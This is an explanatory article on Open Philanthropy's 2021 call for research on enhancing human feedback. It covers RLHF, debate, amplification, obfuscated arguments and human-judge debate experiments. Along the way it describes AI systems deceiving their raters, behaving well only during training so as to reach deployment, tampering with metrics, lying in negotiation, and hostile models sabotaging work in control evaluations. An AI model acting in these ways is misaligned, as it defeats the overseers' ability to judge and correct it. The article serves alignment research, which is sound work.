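# Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for research on techniques for enhancing human feedback

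## What the call asked for and who was funded

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published a call for research proposals on AI alignment in October 2021. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers meant, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. A common way to steer a model is to have people rate what it does and train it towards what they rate highly. This becomes unreliable when the model's work draws on knowledge the raters lack, because they can no longer tell good work from work that only looks good. In one part of the call, titled "techniques for enhancing human feedback", Open Philanthropy asked researchers for ways around this problem. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote the description of that part.

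### The request and its terms

In the background to Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote that AI systems could plausibly do the vast majority of productive labour later this century. They worried that such systems might acquire objectives nobody wanted and hold on to power to pursue them, leaving people with little influence over the future. They added that these views might not represent Open Philanthropy as a whole.

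They assumed that advanced systems would be large neural networks and that developers might shape the systems' objectives with reward signals from human evaluators. They saw four ways this could fail. The feedback could be inadequate because the behaviour has consequences that are too difficult or too slow for people to evaluate. The system could deceive its evaluators by acting in ways that look good but turn out badly. It could misgeneralise competently, which means that it receives good feedback and behaves well throughout training, but then skilfully pursues the wrong objective in a new kind of situation. Or it could misgeneralise deceptively, behaving well in training in order to reach deployment, where it has a better chance of achieving its actual objective.

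Cotra's direction addresses the first of these, inadequate feedback, which is closely related to the deception of evaluators. Open Philanthropy's 2021 draft of the request treated deception as a special case of inadequate feedback, which makes sense, since no system can fool a rater who sees every consequence. The published version lists the two separately and points out that deception sets the system against its designers.

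The other three directions were measuring and forecasting risks, interpretability (working out the mechanisms inside neural networks), and truthful and honest AI. The last overlaps with Cotra's direction, because a model that accurately reports the consequences of its own actions makes its raters' work easier. Beckstead and Bergal gave that as one reason to want such models.

Anyone could apply, whether or not they belonged to a university or company. The draft call capped requests at $750,000 and set a deadline of 1 December 2021. The final call allowed up to $1M over up to two years, with proposals due on 10 January 2022, later extended to 17 January. Applicants had to submit a project description of two to five pages explaining how success would help avoid inadequate feedback or misgeneralisation, or otherwise make a loss of human influence less likely. Open Philanthropy warned that it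 would examine this explanation critically. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models, which outsiders could by then fine-tune for a fee. This mattered to academic groups because the models anyone could download in 2021, such as GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, were much weaker.

### How a model learns from ratings

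Cotra's direction was meant to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2023, RLHF had become the main way to fine-tune large language models before release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). The paper divides RLHF into three steps.

The first is to collect feedback. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, say, and a person marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that takes an answer and returns a score, so that its scores agree with people's choices. For pairwise comparisons Casper and colleagues name cross-entropy as a suitable loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In its usual form, for a pair in which the person preferred answer *a* to answer *b*, it reads:

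loss = −log σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores, and σ converts the difference between them into a predicted probability that a person will prefer *a*. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If *a* scores two points higher than *b*, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13, whereas the loss is 2.13 if *b* scores two points higher. Training on thousands of pairs moves the scores towards agreement with the raters.

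The third step is reinforcement learning. The original model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the original model to raise its average score, typically with a penalty for changing it too much. Developers repeat this cycle several times.

The formula takes into account only which answer a person picked, not whether it was true. Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a wrong but confident one on an unfamiliar subject, and 70% of them pick the wrong one. The loss is lowest when σ of the gap between the two scores equals 0.7, so the wrong answer scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. More ratings from similar people only make that estimate more precise. Careless mistakes do less harm, because they fall on both sides and at worst blur the gap between a good answer and a bad one. But a preference for confident prose that most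 raters share shifts the scores in the same direction every time, and reinforcement learning then searches for answers that exploit it.

Casper and colleagues describe a case in which this happened with a simulated robot hand. Krakovna and colleagues had trained it to grasp an object in three dimensions, using ratings from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the raters' viewpoint and the object, so it looked to them as if it was grasping the object. Casper and colleagues consider such hidden information a tractable problem, meaning that better procedures within RLHF could address it. They are more pessimistic about tasks that people judge badly even with full information and plenty of time, and about people's susceptibility to being misled. They call these problems fundamental, meaning that a full solution would require a method that is no longer RLHF,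 although they admit that the boundary is not sharp. Cotra's research direction covers both kinds of problem.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* begins with the danger of training models on an outcome metric, a measured result such as quarterly profit, instead of on human ratings. A sufficiently intelligent model might find that the easiest way to raise profits is to steal, to manipulate whoever keeps the records, or to capture the regulators so that the firm can sell shoddy goods. More generally, the surest way to get a high score may be to gain enough power to tamper with the measurement, and to deceive or disempower the people who would object.

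Cotra thought human feedback was significantly safer than rewarding a model for profit. An evaluator inspects an action and rates how good it is likely to be, all things considered. Much of the protection comes from judging the action itself, since profit reflects only the result and a successful theft raises it as surely as a successful product. Ratings can therefore discourage blatant theft. They can also reward habits that help people keep control, and Cotra gives the example of a model explaining why an action it proposes would be beneficial. Casper and colleagues later made the more general point that human feedback can reduce reward gaming compared with a hand-specified proxy.

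The protection works only when the rater understands what the model is doing. Cotra imagines a model that has learned to avoid obvious theft and instead enters into obscure financial contracts that amount to theft. A rater who sees nothing wrong with the contracts approves them, and training reinforces the behavior. Raters could mark down everything they don't understand, but she thinks this would also rule out good actions. The resulting model would then be much less valuable than it could have been, and might lose out to models trained to make a profit.

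So if raters approve what they cannot understand, they let the theft through, and if they reject it, their developer loses the market to less careful competitors. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker because it depends on competitors who train on raw outcomes doing well enough, for long enough, before anything goes visibly wrong. Cotra says only that this may happen. If it did not, rejecting what raters cannot understand would be much more attractive than she allows, at least where mistakes do serious harm. She proposes improving raters' judgment so that they can give adequate feedback even where the model is more capable or knowledgeable than they are, and nobody needs to fall back on outcome metrics.

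### Questions, strategies and preferences

Cotra offered four questions as examples of what projects might explore, three of which put the rater at a particular kind of disadvantage.

- How can evaluators who do not know a subject, such as economics or computer science, give feedback that leads a model to explain it accurately?
- How can they give feedback to an agent acting in a virtual environment that is partly hidden from them, or that runs on internal dynamics they do not understand?
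- How can they train a model to translate accurately between English and a language they cannot read?
- How does a model behave when its training combines an outcome metric with human feedback, and the metric favours something undesirable that evaluators cannot consistently detect?

She illustrates the last question with a negotiation game in which the metric is money won and the undesirable behaviour is lying. Suppose a lie wins ten points' worth of money, and raters deduct thirty points whenever they notice one. If they notice one lie in five, a lie gains ten points and loses six on average, so training favours lying, especially the lies that raters are worst at noticing. A larger penalty could reverse this, but it would also increase the punishment for any honest statements that raters mistake for lies.

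She also suggested four strategies. Developers could train helper models to point out flaws or contradictions in another model's statements, or to fetch relevant information from the internet. Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge, is an example of this strategy. Developers could also break the evaluation of a complex task into sub-questions that people can answer more confidently, which is close to what researchers call amplification. They could train a model on a curriculum of ratings given after one minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then test whether it generalises to the judgments people reach after, say, five hours. Finally, they could use automated quality checks to discard ratings that are likely to be wrong, or to give extra weight to those likely to be right.

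Helpers and sub-questions are meant to improve the ratings themselves. The curriculum leaves each rating as it is and relies on the model to learn the direction in which people's views move as they think for longer, which it may not do. Quality checks should work well against slips and inconsistency, but they are less useful against an error that nearly all raters share, because the mistaken ratings agree with one another. Catching such an error requires some independent sign that the ratings are wrong.

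The baseline for every technique was naive human feedback, meaning ratings from people with no tools, helpers or special procedure. Cotra was especially interested in three kinds of proposal. The first were projects that fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, or another large generative model. The second were projects in which non-experts evaluated work that calls for expertise, such as legal or medical advice, programming or physics questions. This resembles the set-up known as sandwiching, and it lets real experts check afterwards whether the raters were right. The third were systematic studies of how each technique changes the way performance scales with the amount of human labour. Scaling matters because a technique that does no better than plain ratings at a hundred hours of work might still be the better choice if it keeps improving with more labour after plain ratings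 have stopped.

### The recipients and the money

Beckstead left Open Philanthropy in 2021, before the proposals were due. Cotra (2023) recalls in *New roles on my team* that Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson left the same year, and that Bergal, who had worked half-time on the technical safety team and was its only remaining member, took over the call. The awards date from April 2022.

Open Philanthropy lists seven recipients for Cotra's research direction, all at universities: Yoav Artzi (Cornell), Samuel Bowman (New York University), Greg Durrett (Texas at Austin), Faramarz Fekri (Georgia Institute of Technology), Daniel Kang (Illinois), Mohit Iyyer (Massachusetts, Amherst) and Victor Veitch (Chicago). The listing gives no project titles.

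The list has changed over time. A 2022 version, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, lists Gabriel Recchia under this direction but does not yet include Kang. Later versions omit Recchia and the three other people who had no institution beside their names on the early list, which looks more like a change in how the funder lists individuals than a judgment of his project. Open Philanthropy separately recommended $408,255 over two years to Modulo Research for work led by Recchia, including sandwiching experiments with large language models.

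The published total covers all the directions together. It was $14,459,002 in the 2022 version and $15,700,072 after an update in March 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation that is Open Philanthropy's largest funding partner, lists $16,604,737 as of May 2025 on its page *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Neither funder divides the total by direction or by person, so the amount that went to human feedback is unclear. Seven projects at the default ceiling would come to $7M, and an equal split among the 24 people on the latest list would give this direction about $4.8M. Both figures are rough, because the ceiling allowed exceptions and nothing suggests that the shares were equal. The call was large for its time. Cotra estimated Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2022 at about $25M, and the call's original total would be more than half of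 that.

### Later grants and the 2025 call

Bowman received further support outside the call. Open Philanthropy recommended $40,000 over three years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists university researchers, for his project to develop a dataset and methods for research on aligning language models. It also recommended three grants of $100,000 each to support Samet Oymak, Jason Lee at Princeton and Dimitris Papailiopoulos at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in empirical and theoretical research on scalable oversight, which is supervision meant to stay reliable when a model outperforms its supervisors.

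Open Philanthropy's next broad call for technical safety research, its *Request for Proposals* (2025), set aside roughly $40M to spend over five months and listed 21 research areas. Improving human feedback no longer had its own heading. The nearest equivalent was "reward hacking of human oversight", the study of models that trick their raters into giving them undeserved scores. It was not among the eight favourite areas that Open Philanthropy marked with a star.

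The emphasis had also changed. In the accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy asked chiefly for experiments that show how models exploit human error, preferably in realistic settings and with egregiously bad outputs that raters still score highly. Its example projects included new methods for correcting raters' mistakes, provided they hold up when a model optimises against them. A starred area, control evaluations, also covered debate and similar protocols. In these evaluations, a red team controls some or all of the AIs in a protocol and tries to sabotage the work without getting caught. This measures how much damage a hostile model could do inside a debate, but not whether training on the judge's verdicts produces a better model, which was the sort of thing Cotra had wanted to know.

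Open Philanthropy justified its stricter position by saying that most techniques that might make early advanced AI safe rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely, and that oversight protocols could also fail as systems grow more intelligent. Demand for the money was strong. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped raise its giving for technical AI safety from $46M in 2024 to $157M in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Cotra left the organisation that year.

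By late 2026, the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had announced $160M for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 paper on debate that Cotra's document had linked to (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). That is nearly ten times the total for the 2021 call. The announcement describes Resolution's purpose only as scaling up rigorous alignment research and does not say how much of the work will concern human feedback.

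## The theory behind the call and the objections to it

Two of the strategies in the call, debate and amplification, came from papers published in 2018. Cotra linked to both papers and to an OpenAI post about training a model to summarise text from human feedback. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the call in the Alignment Newsletter, added a third idea from the same year, recursive reward modeling.

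For example, a hospital might have a hundred-page design for a new patient records system and ask a model to name the largest risk in building it. The person who has to rate the model's answer is not an engineer and has only an hour. In all three proposals, AI models help this person, but in different ways.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a zero-sum game between two models. Each model gives an answer to a question, possibly the same one. The models then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person judges which model gave the most true and useful information. Each model is trained to win.

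In the hospital's case, the first model might answer that the largest risk is losing records if the main server fails. The second answers that a supplier's shared password is the larger risk, and points out that the design includes a backup server, described on page 40. The first replies that, according to page 71, the backup copies the records only once a week. The rater can check both pages in a few minutes, and the second model loses if it can't answer the point about weekly copying.

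Irving and colleagues' proposal assumes that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, each model does best by being honest, because its opponent will expose any falsehood. The rater also doesn't need to hear every argument about the design. Each side picks its strongest objection at every turn, so a single line of argument is evidence about all the others. After training, the developer can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

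To show how far this could extend what a judge can decide, they used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Who takes part | What H has to settle | Problems within reach |
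|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | H(q) | P |
| One model offers x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A second model replies with y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The models keep alternating, with more turns for longer questions | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. It corresponds to ordinary ratings, where the rater has to recognise that what a model did is good but may not have been able to do it. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is much larger than NP. The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE can take the form of the last row. One debater chooses the ∃ moves and the other the ∀ moves, and the first debater can force a win exactly when the statement is true.

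For example, suppose a debater claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. The debater must also split its total into primes below 512 and primes above. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of the debater's two counts is wrong, and the opponent points out a wrong one. The debater then has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A hundred rounds would settle the count up to 2¹⁰⁰, although no judge could test that many numbers.

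Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It assumes that the debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final step. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a model could exploit this. Many real judgments also depend on weighing a lot of weak evidence, while a debate narrows to one point. A debater can summarize the evidence and let its opponent attack any part of the summary, which works when the parts add up but may not otherwise. Training might also go in circles if two honest models forget how to expose lies and one of them starts winning by lying again.

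The original debate framework was unrealistic in that the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest debater can always succeed in a polynomial number of steps, even if its dishonest opponent uses exponentially many. These protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the 2018 paper had left open. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes one version, in which a model works through a long computation and states the probability of each next bit. The other model can stop it at any probability it disputes, and the judge then has to settle only that probability.

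### Amplification and recursive reward modeling

Amplification has no opponent. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, instead let the person hand out parts of the problem to copies of the model. For the hospital's question, the loop would run like this:

1. The rater splits the question into smaller ones, such as what happens if the main server fails, who can log in, and how the old records will move across.
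2. Copies of the current model answer these.
3. The rater combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that combined answer directly, a step known as distillation, and start again with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the rater gets no useful help from it and the model learns only what the rater can answer unaided. The rater can then use the model's simple answers to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. Nobody has to read the whole design, because the questions can be split until each concerns a single passage. If every question is split into five and the splitting goes four levels deep, the final answer draws on 625 small ones. A second model learns to imitate how the rater splits questions and combines answers, which saves the rater time.

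Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. Models trained with amplification learned the tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. Amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments show that the loop can work when someone knows how to divide the problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide real problems.

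That is a serious gap, because the hospital's rater may never think to ask how often the backup runs. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to mention it. Irving and colleagues saw this as an apparent advantage of debate, but noted that amplification could have the same advantage if developers trained a model to ask the questions most likely to expose inconsistent answers. In theory, the two methods can handle a similar range of problems, since problems in PSPACE can be described either as long games or as questions that split repeatedly into smaller ones.

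*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) kept the reward model of RLHF and proposed training models in stages, with each model helping people rate the next. Developers first train a model, A₁, with ordinary ratings on a task people can judge, such as summarising one chapter of the hospital's design. A₁ then helps people rate A₂, which analyses the risks of the whole design. A₂ could in turn help them rate A₃, which writes designs.

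This requires each evaluation to be easier than the task it evaluates. Leike and colleagues expect that to be true of many tasks. Their example is peer review, which takes much less work than writing a good paper. It fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but they argue that also asking for an explanation avoids the problem.

The evaluation also has to be complete. If the rater and A₁ never consider what the system will cost to run, A₂ may learn to say anything about cost. A₁'s mistakes also carry over into the ratings that train A₂, which then helps train A₃. Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes would grow from stage to stage or developers could get the process to correct itself.

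### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, described tests of the debate protocol with human debaters and judges. They closed several loopholes but found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

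Prime numbers again give the clearest example. A quick test can show that the product of two enormous primes is not itself prime, but finding its factors may take far too long. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible divisors into a million ranges and asserts, for each range, that nothing in it divides the number. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but cannot say which without finding a factor. Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help, because he doesn't know either. A judge who accepts arguments in which nobody can point to a mistake will accept the false claim, but a judge who rejects them will also reject long arguments that happen to be correct.

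This shows that the premise about lying can fail for debaters with realistic limits, though it doesn't contradict the PSPACE result, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor. The 2023 protocols don't remove the difficulty, since they require the honest debater to carry out the computation in steps that a person could check. A strong model may reach its answer by a shortcut that would take too long to write out in such steps. Splitting the answer into parts and examining only some of them avoids writing it all out, but it also lets a liar hide the flaw among the parts.

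*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) revises the 2023 protocols in response. One model, the prover, still splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. The two models then debate whether these probabilities are too high or too low.

Suppose an argument depends on a hundred smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong, because no computation it could feasibly run would distinguish the false claim from the others. But a 1% chance of error in each of a hundred claims means one expected error, which is enough to defeat an argument that needs every claim to be true. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing by using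 an argument with a flaw that it cannot find itself.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main condition is stability, which means the question can be broken down in a way that small changes to the estimates make little difference to the final answer. A correct proof with a hundred indispensable steps doesn't meet this condition, because rating each step at 99% makes the proof look as doubtful as the liar's argument. A conclusion supported by many separate pieces of evidence is more likely to meet it. The value of the result depends heavily on how many of the questions people would want to ask an advanced model are stable in this sense, which is unknown. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since offered a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a stronger kind of equilibrium,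 in which a debater's strategy is best whatever the opponent does.

### Cotra's case for practising on existing models

All of these results rest on the assumption that the judge answers the small questions correctly. Cotra wanted researchers to find out what happens when the judges are actual people. In March 2021, seven months before the call, she argued that they could start with "narrowly superhuman" models, by which she meant models that are better than some group of people at a particular task.

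Her main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about illness that it could probably advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But it had been trained to continue text, so it was liable to answer as a random internet user might. The problem was how people who knew less medicine than GPT-3 could get its best advice and know that they had got it. OpenAI's work on summaries, which the call also linked to, had solved an easier version of this problem. It was easier because raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one, even though the model wrote better summaries than the people whose examples it was first trained on.

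For the harder version, Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Researchers might first use feedback from expert programmers to train a model to write short programs. They would then try to train an equally good model using feedback only from people who cannot code, giving them whatever help the researchers could devise, such as models that explain technical terms or a way to split the work among many raters. Comparing the two models would show how close the second group had come to matching the experts. She suggested doing the same with economics, physics and translation.

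John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed out that this is a real test only if the experts take no part in the second training process and none of their data enters it. Otherwise, the amateurs might succeed only because some of the experts' knowledge had reached the model by another route. Cotra agreed with this condition and said she should have emphasised it more.

A method that works for amateurs might still fail once a model surpasses the experts too. Cotra thought that if the same techniques worked in several fields and for raters of different ability, there was no particular reason they would stop working just as a model overtook the best human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who commented on a draft, saw several possible reasons. A later model might be able to model its raters' psychology in detail, developers might optimise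 it much harder, or its own actions might change the situations it faces. He wanted researchers to list the conditions that held in their experiments before relying on the results elsewhere. This seems fair, and Cotra's argument is strongest for models only slightly better than the experts.

### The objections

Yudkowsky's larger objection was that better feedback doesn't explain how the model works. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. He was more hopeful about research into the model's internals than about cleverer ways to shape its behavior from outside, and he expected disaster if superhuman systems were still so poorly understood. Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, agreed and called research into the transparency of language models the most valuable kind of standard machine-learning research.

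Cotra replied that she was also excited about transparency and that her proposal had room for it. But she doubted that tools for inspecting a network's parts would be enough when the model used concepts that people do not have. The call later made interpretability a separate research direction, so Open Philanthropy did not have to choose between the two approaches. Yudkowsky did like OpenAI's work on summaries, and he endorsed Cotra's description of his view as "cautious relative optimism" compared with most other alignment work done outside MIRI.

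Hubinger's more practical worry was that researchers who set out to make GPT-3 good at medical advice might spend most of their time on details peculiar to medicine. He would have preferred to ask them to make it answer honestly. Cotra feared that this would produce work on falsehoods that people could easily spot, when the interesting cases were those in which the model had knowledge that people lacked. Hubinger found that persuasive but still expected a good deal of wasted product engineering.

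Wentworth thought any project that relied entirely on human feedback to measure its success was doomed. He argued that a model trained on people's approval learns to produce what looks good to them, so the most impressive demonstrations may come from the projects that have gone most wrong. For example, someone who asks for a fusion power plant design probably wants one that nobody can turn into a bomb, but may not think to say so or know how to check.

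He exempted sandwiching, because its experts can catch work that only looks good, and he thought it the most promising part of the proposal. But he thought there was an 80% chance that nobody could solve it in a way that carried over between fields without a major conceptual advance. As evidence, he pointed out that a company owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows both, and that centuries of practice have not fixed this.

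Cotra answered that few people had yet used models to work on the problem, and that trying to solve it might produce the missing ideas. Shah suggested that the owner could do as well as the expert after studying the relevant law for a year, and that amplification might achieve something similar with a very large team of copies. Wentworth was not convinced, because each member of such a team thinks only briefly and nobody sees the whole problem. Cotra described how it might work for someone choosing where to live, with some copies each assessing one feature of one neighbourhood and others combining the results. Christiano said only that if all went well the team would be like one person thinking for a long time, and that nobody knew whether all would go well. The dispute is about how many hard problems can be divided up as easily as choosing where to live.

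Another commenter pointed out that amateurs and experts may disagree on moral questions without either group being wrong, so matching the experts would not show that the method had worked. This limits sandwiching to subjects where the experts' answers can reasonably be treated as correct, which include medicine, programming and most of Cotra's other examples.

Cotra had less to say about models that behave well only during training. Better ratings would not expose such a model, because it would do nothing bad during training for people to rate. She conceded that this was a weakness of her suggested projects, but argued that most other research did not address the danger directly either, that weaker models would probably show milder forms of the behaviour that researchers could study, and that ordinary failures of supervision made up a significant part of the risk.

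In 2022 Cotra herself made a more pessimistic argument about human feedback. She imagined a company that trains a very capable model on human ratings of its work across a wide range of tasks and takes only the obvious precautions. When the raters are mistaken, the model scores better by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest, so training teaches it to manage their impressions. She concluded that without specific countermeasures, this approach would probably lead to AI systems taking control from people.

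A reader asked Cotra whether she had given up on her earlier proposal. She answered that she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching, and that she had assumed naive precautions in order to contrast them with more promising ones. She thought carefully built versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling could make a significant difference, and that researchers could use sandwiching to test them.

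## Tests of whether raters judge better with help

The simplest way to test a technique for enhancing feedback is to give people questions with known answers and count how often they answer correctly with and without help. Samuel Bowman of New York University (NYU), who received one of the call's awards, took part in several of these tests. Most of his group's experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions that the group wrote about long texts, chiefly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People tend to answer the hardest questions incorrectly after skimming the story but correctly after reading it properly. Researchers can therefore easily create judges who know less than the debaters by limiting how much of the story the judges see.

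### Debates about stories

The group reported a negative first result in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, April 2022). They hired writers to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question about a story and to pick up to three supporting quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They had only the story for some questions, the story and the quotations for others, and the story, quotations and arguments for the rest. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

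One possible reason was that the two writers never replied to each other. Six months later, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also gave judges up to five minutes per judgment and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. Judges with the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the bonuses so that it paid to abstain unless a judge was at least 75% sure.

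*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) then changed the design so that judges could not read the story and saw only the passages that debaters chose to quote, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from NYU's student debate team. Judges could question them, had to state a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

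| Who argued | Judges' accuracy in debate | Judges' accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

How good is 84%? A judge who guesses gets 50%. Even a perfect judge would not reach 100%, because some of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, and Michael and colleagues estimate the ceiling at 92.5%. A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, gives the share of the distance between guessing and the ceiling that each method covers:

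debate: (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50) = 34 / 42.5 = 80%

consultancy: (74 − 50) / (92.5 − 50) = 24 / 42.5 = 56%

The ceiling is a rough estimate based on the debaters' opinions of the questions. If the true ceiling were 100%, the shares would fall to 68% and 48%.

Consultancy looks even worse when the score takes account of judges' confidence. Judges scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge who gives an answer 95% scores about −0.07 if it is right and −4.3 if it is wrong. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by stopping at once and saying 50%. Judges were overconfident in human debates too, since they were right 88% of the time when they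 were at least 95% sure.

The difference between 84% and 74% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and with this many sessions the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers also introduced consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, by which time the participants had changed somewhat and had more practice at debate. The difference remained significant after a correction for differences between judges, but again only just.

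Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. Michael and colleagues attribute this largely to GPT-4 being poor at debating and lying. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated quotations it had already used. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. If that explanation is right, debate should become more useful as models get better at arguing, while a single persuasive adviser should become more dangerous. The judges' mistakes in the sessions with human debaters and consultants fit this explanation. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that a better one would have used. The researchers did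 not find obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw nobody can locate, to be a significant problem, but a question about a short story may give a liar too little room to build one.

### Why the results differ

These three studies differ in several ways, so they don't show that debate fails with two turns and works with more.

The judges in the 2022 studies could learn a good deal by skimming the story, which left less for the arguments to add. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges paid little attention to the arguments. In the later study, the judges had to rely on the debaters, and in 91% of debates the judges initially put the chances at close to even.

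Judges in the later debates could also ask about claims they did not understand, and either debater might have to defend a claim in another round. In the two-turn study, a writer who misled the judge faced at most one reply.

The studies also used different baselines, which probably matters most to anyone deciding whether to use debate. The 2022 studies compared arguments and quotations with the same quotations alone, so the baseline already included much of the debaters' help. Michael and colleagues compared debate with an adviser who is assigned to mislead half the time. They chose this as a worst case of RLHF, but a real model may give the right answer much more often. They did not test judges with the quotations alone. Their result is therefore good evidence that an opponent helps when the expert may be lying, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that arguments add little to well-chosen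 evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate QuALITY questions before judges who again could not read the story. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without help. Choosing more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, as Michael and colleagues had predicted.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when the debaters' only advantage was greater ability.

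That last finding matters for Cotra's purpose because a model that outperforms its raters will often reason better than they do, not just know more. Bowman's group saw the need for a harder test, and in his 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman proposed moving to GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that people trained in another science find difficult even with Google and tens of minutes to spend. He thought full demonstrations with AI debaters would have to wait for better models. At the time, GPT-4 with web search answered 39% of the questions correctly.

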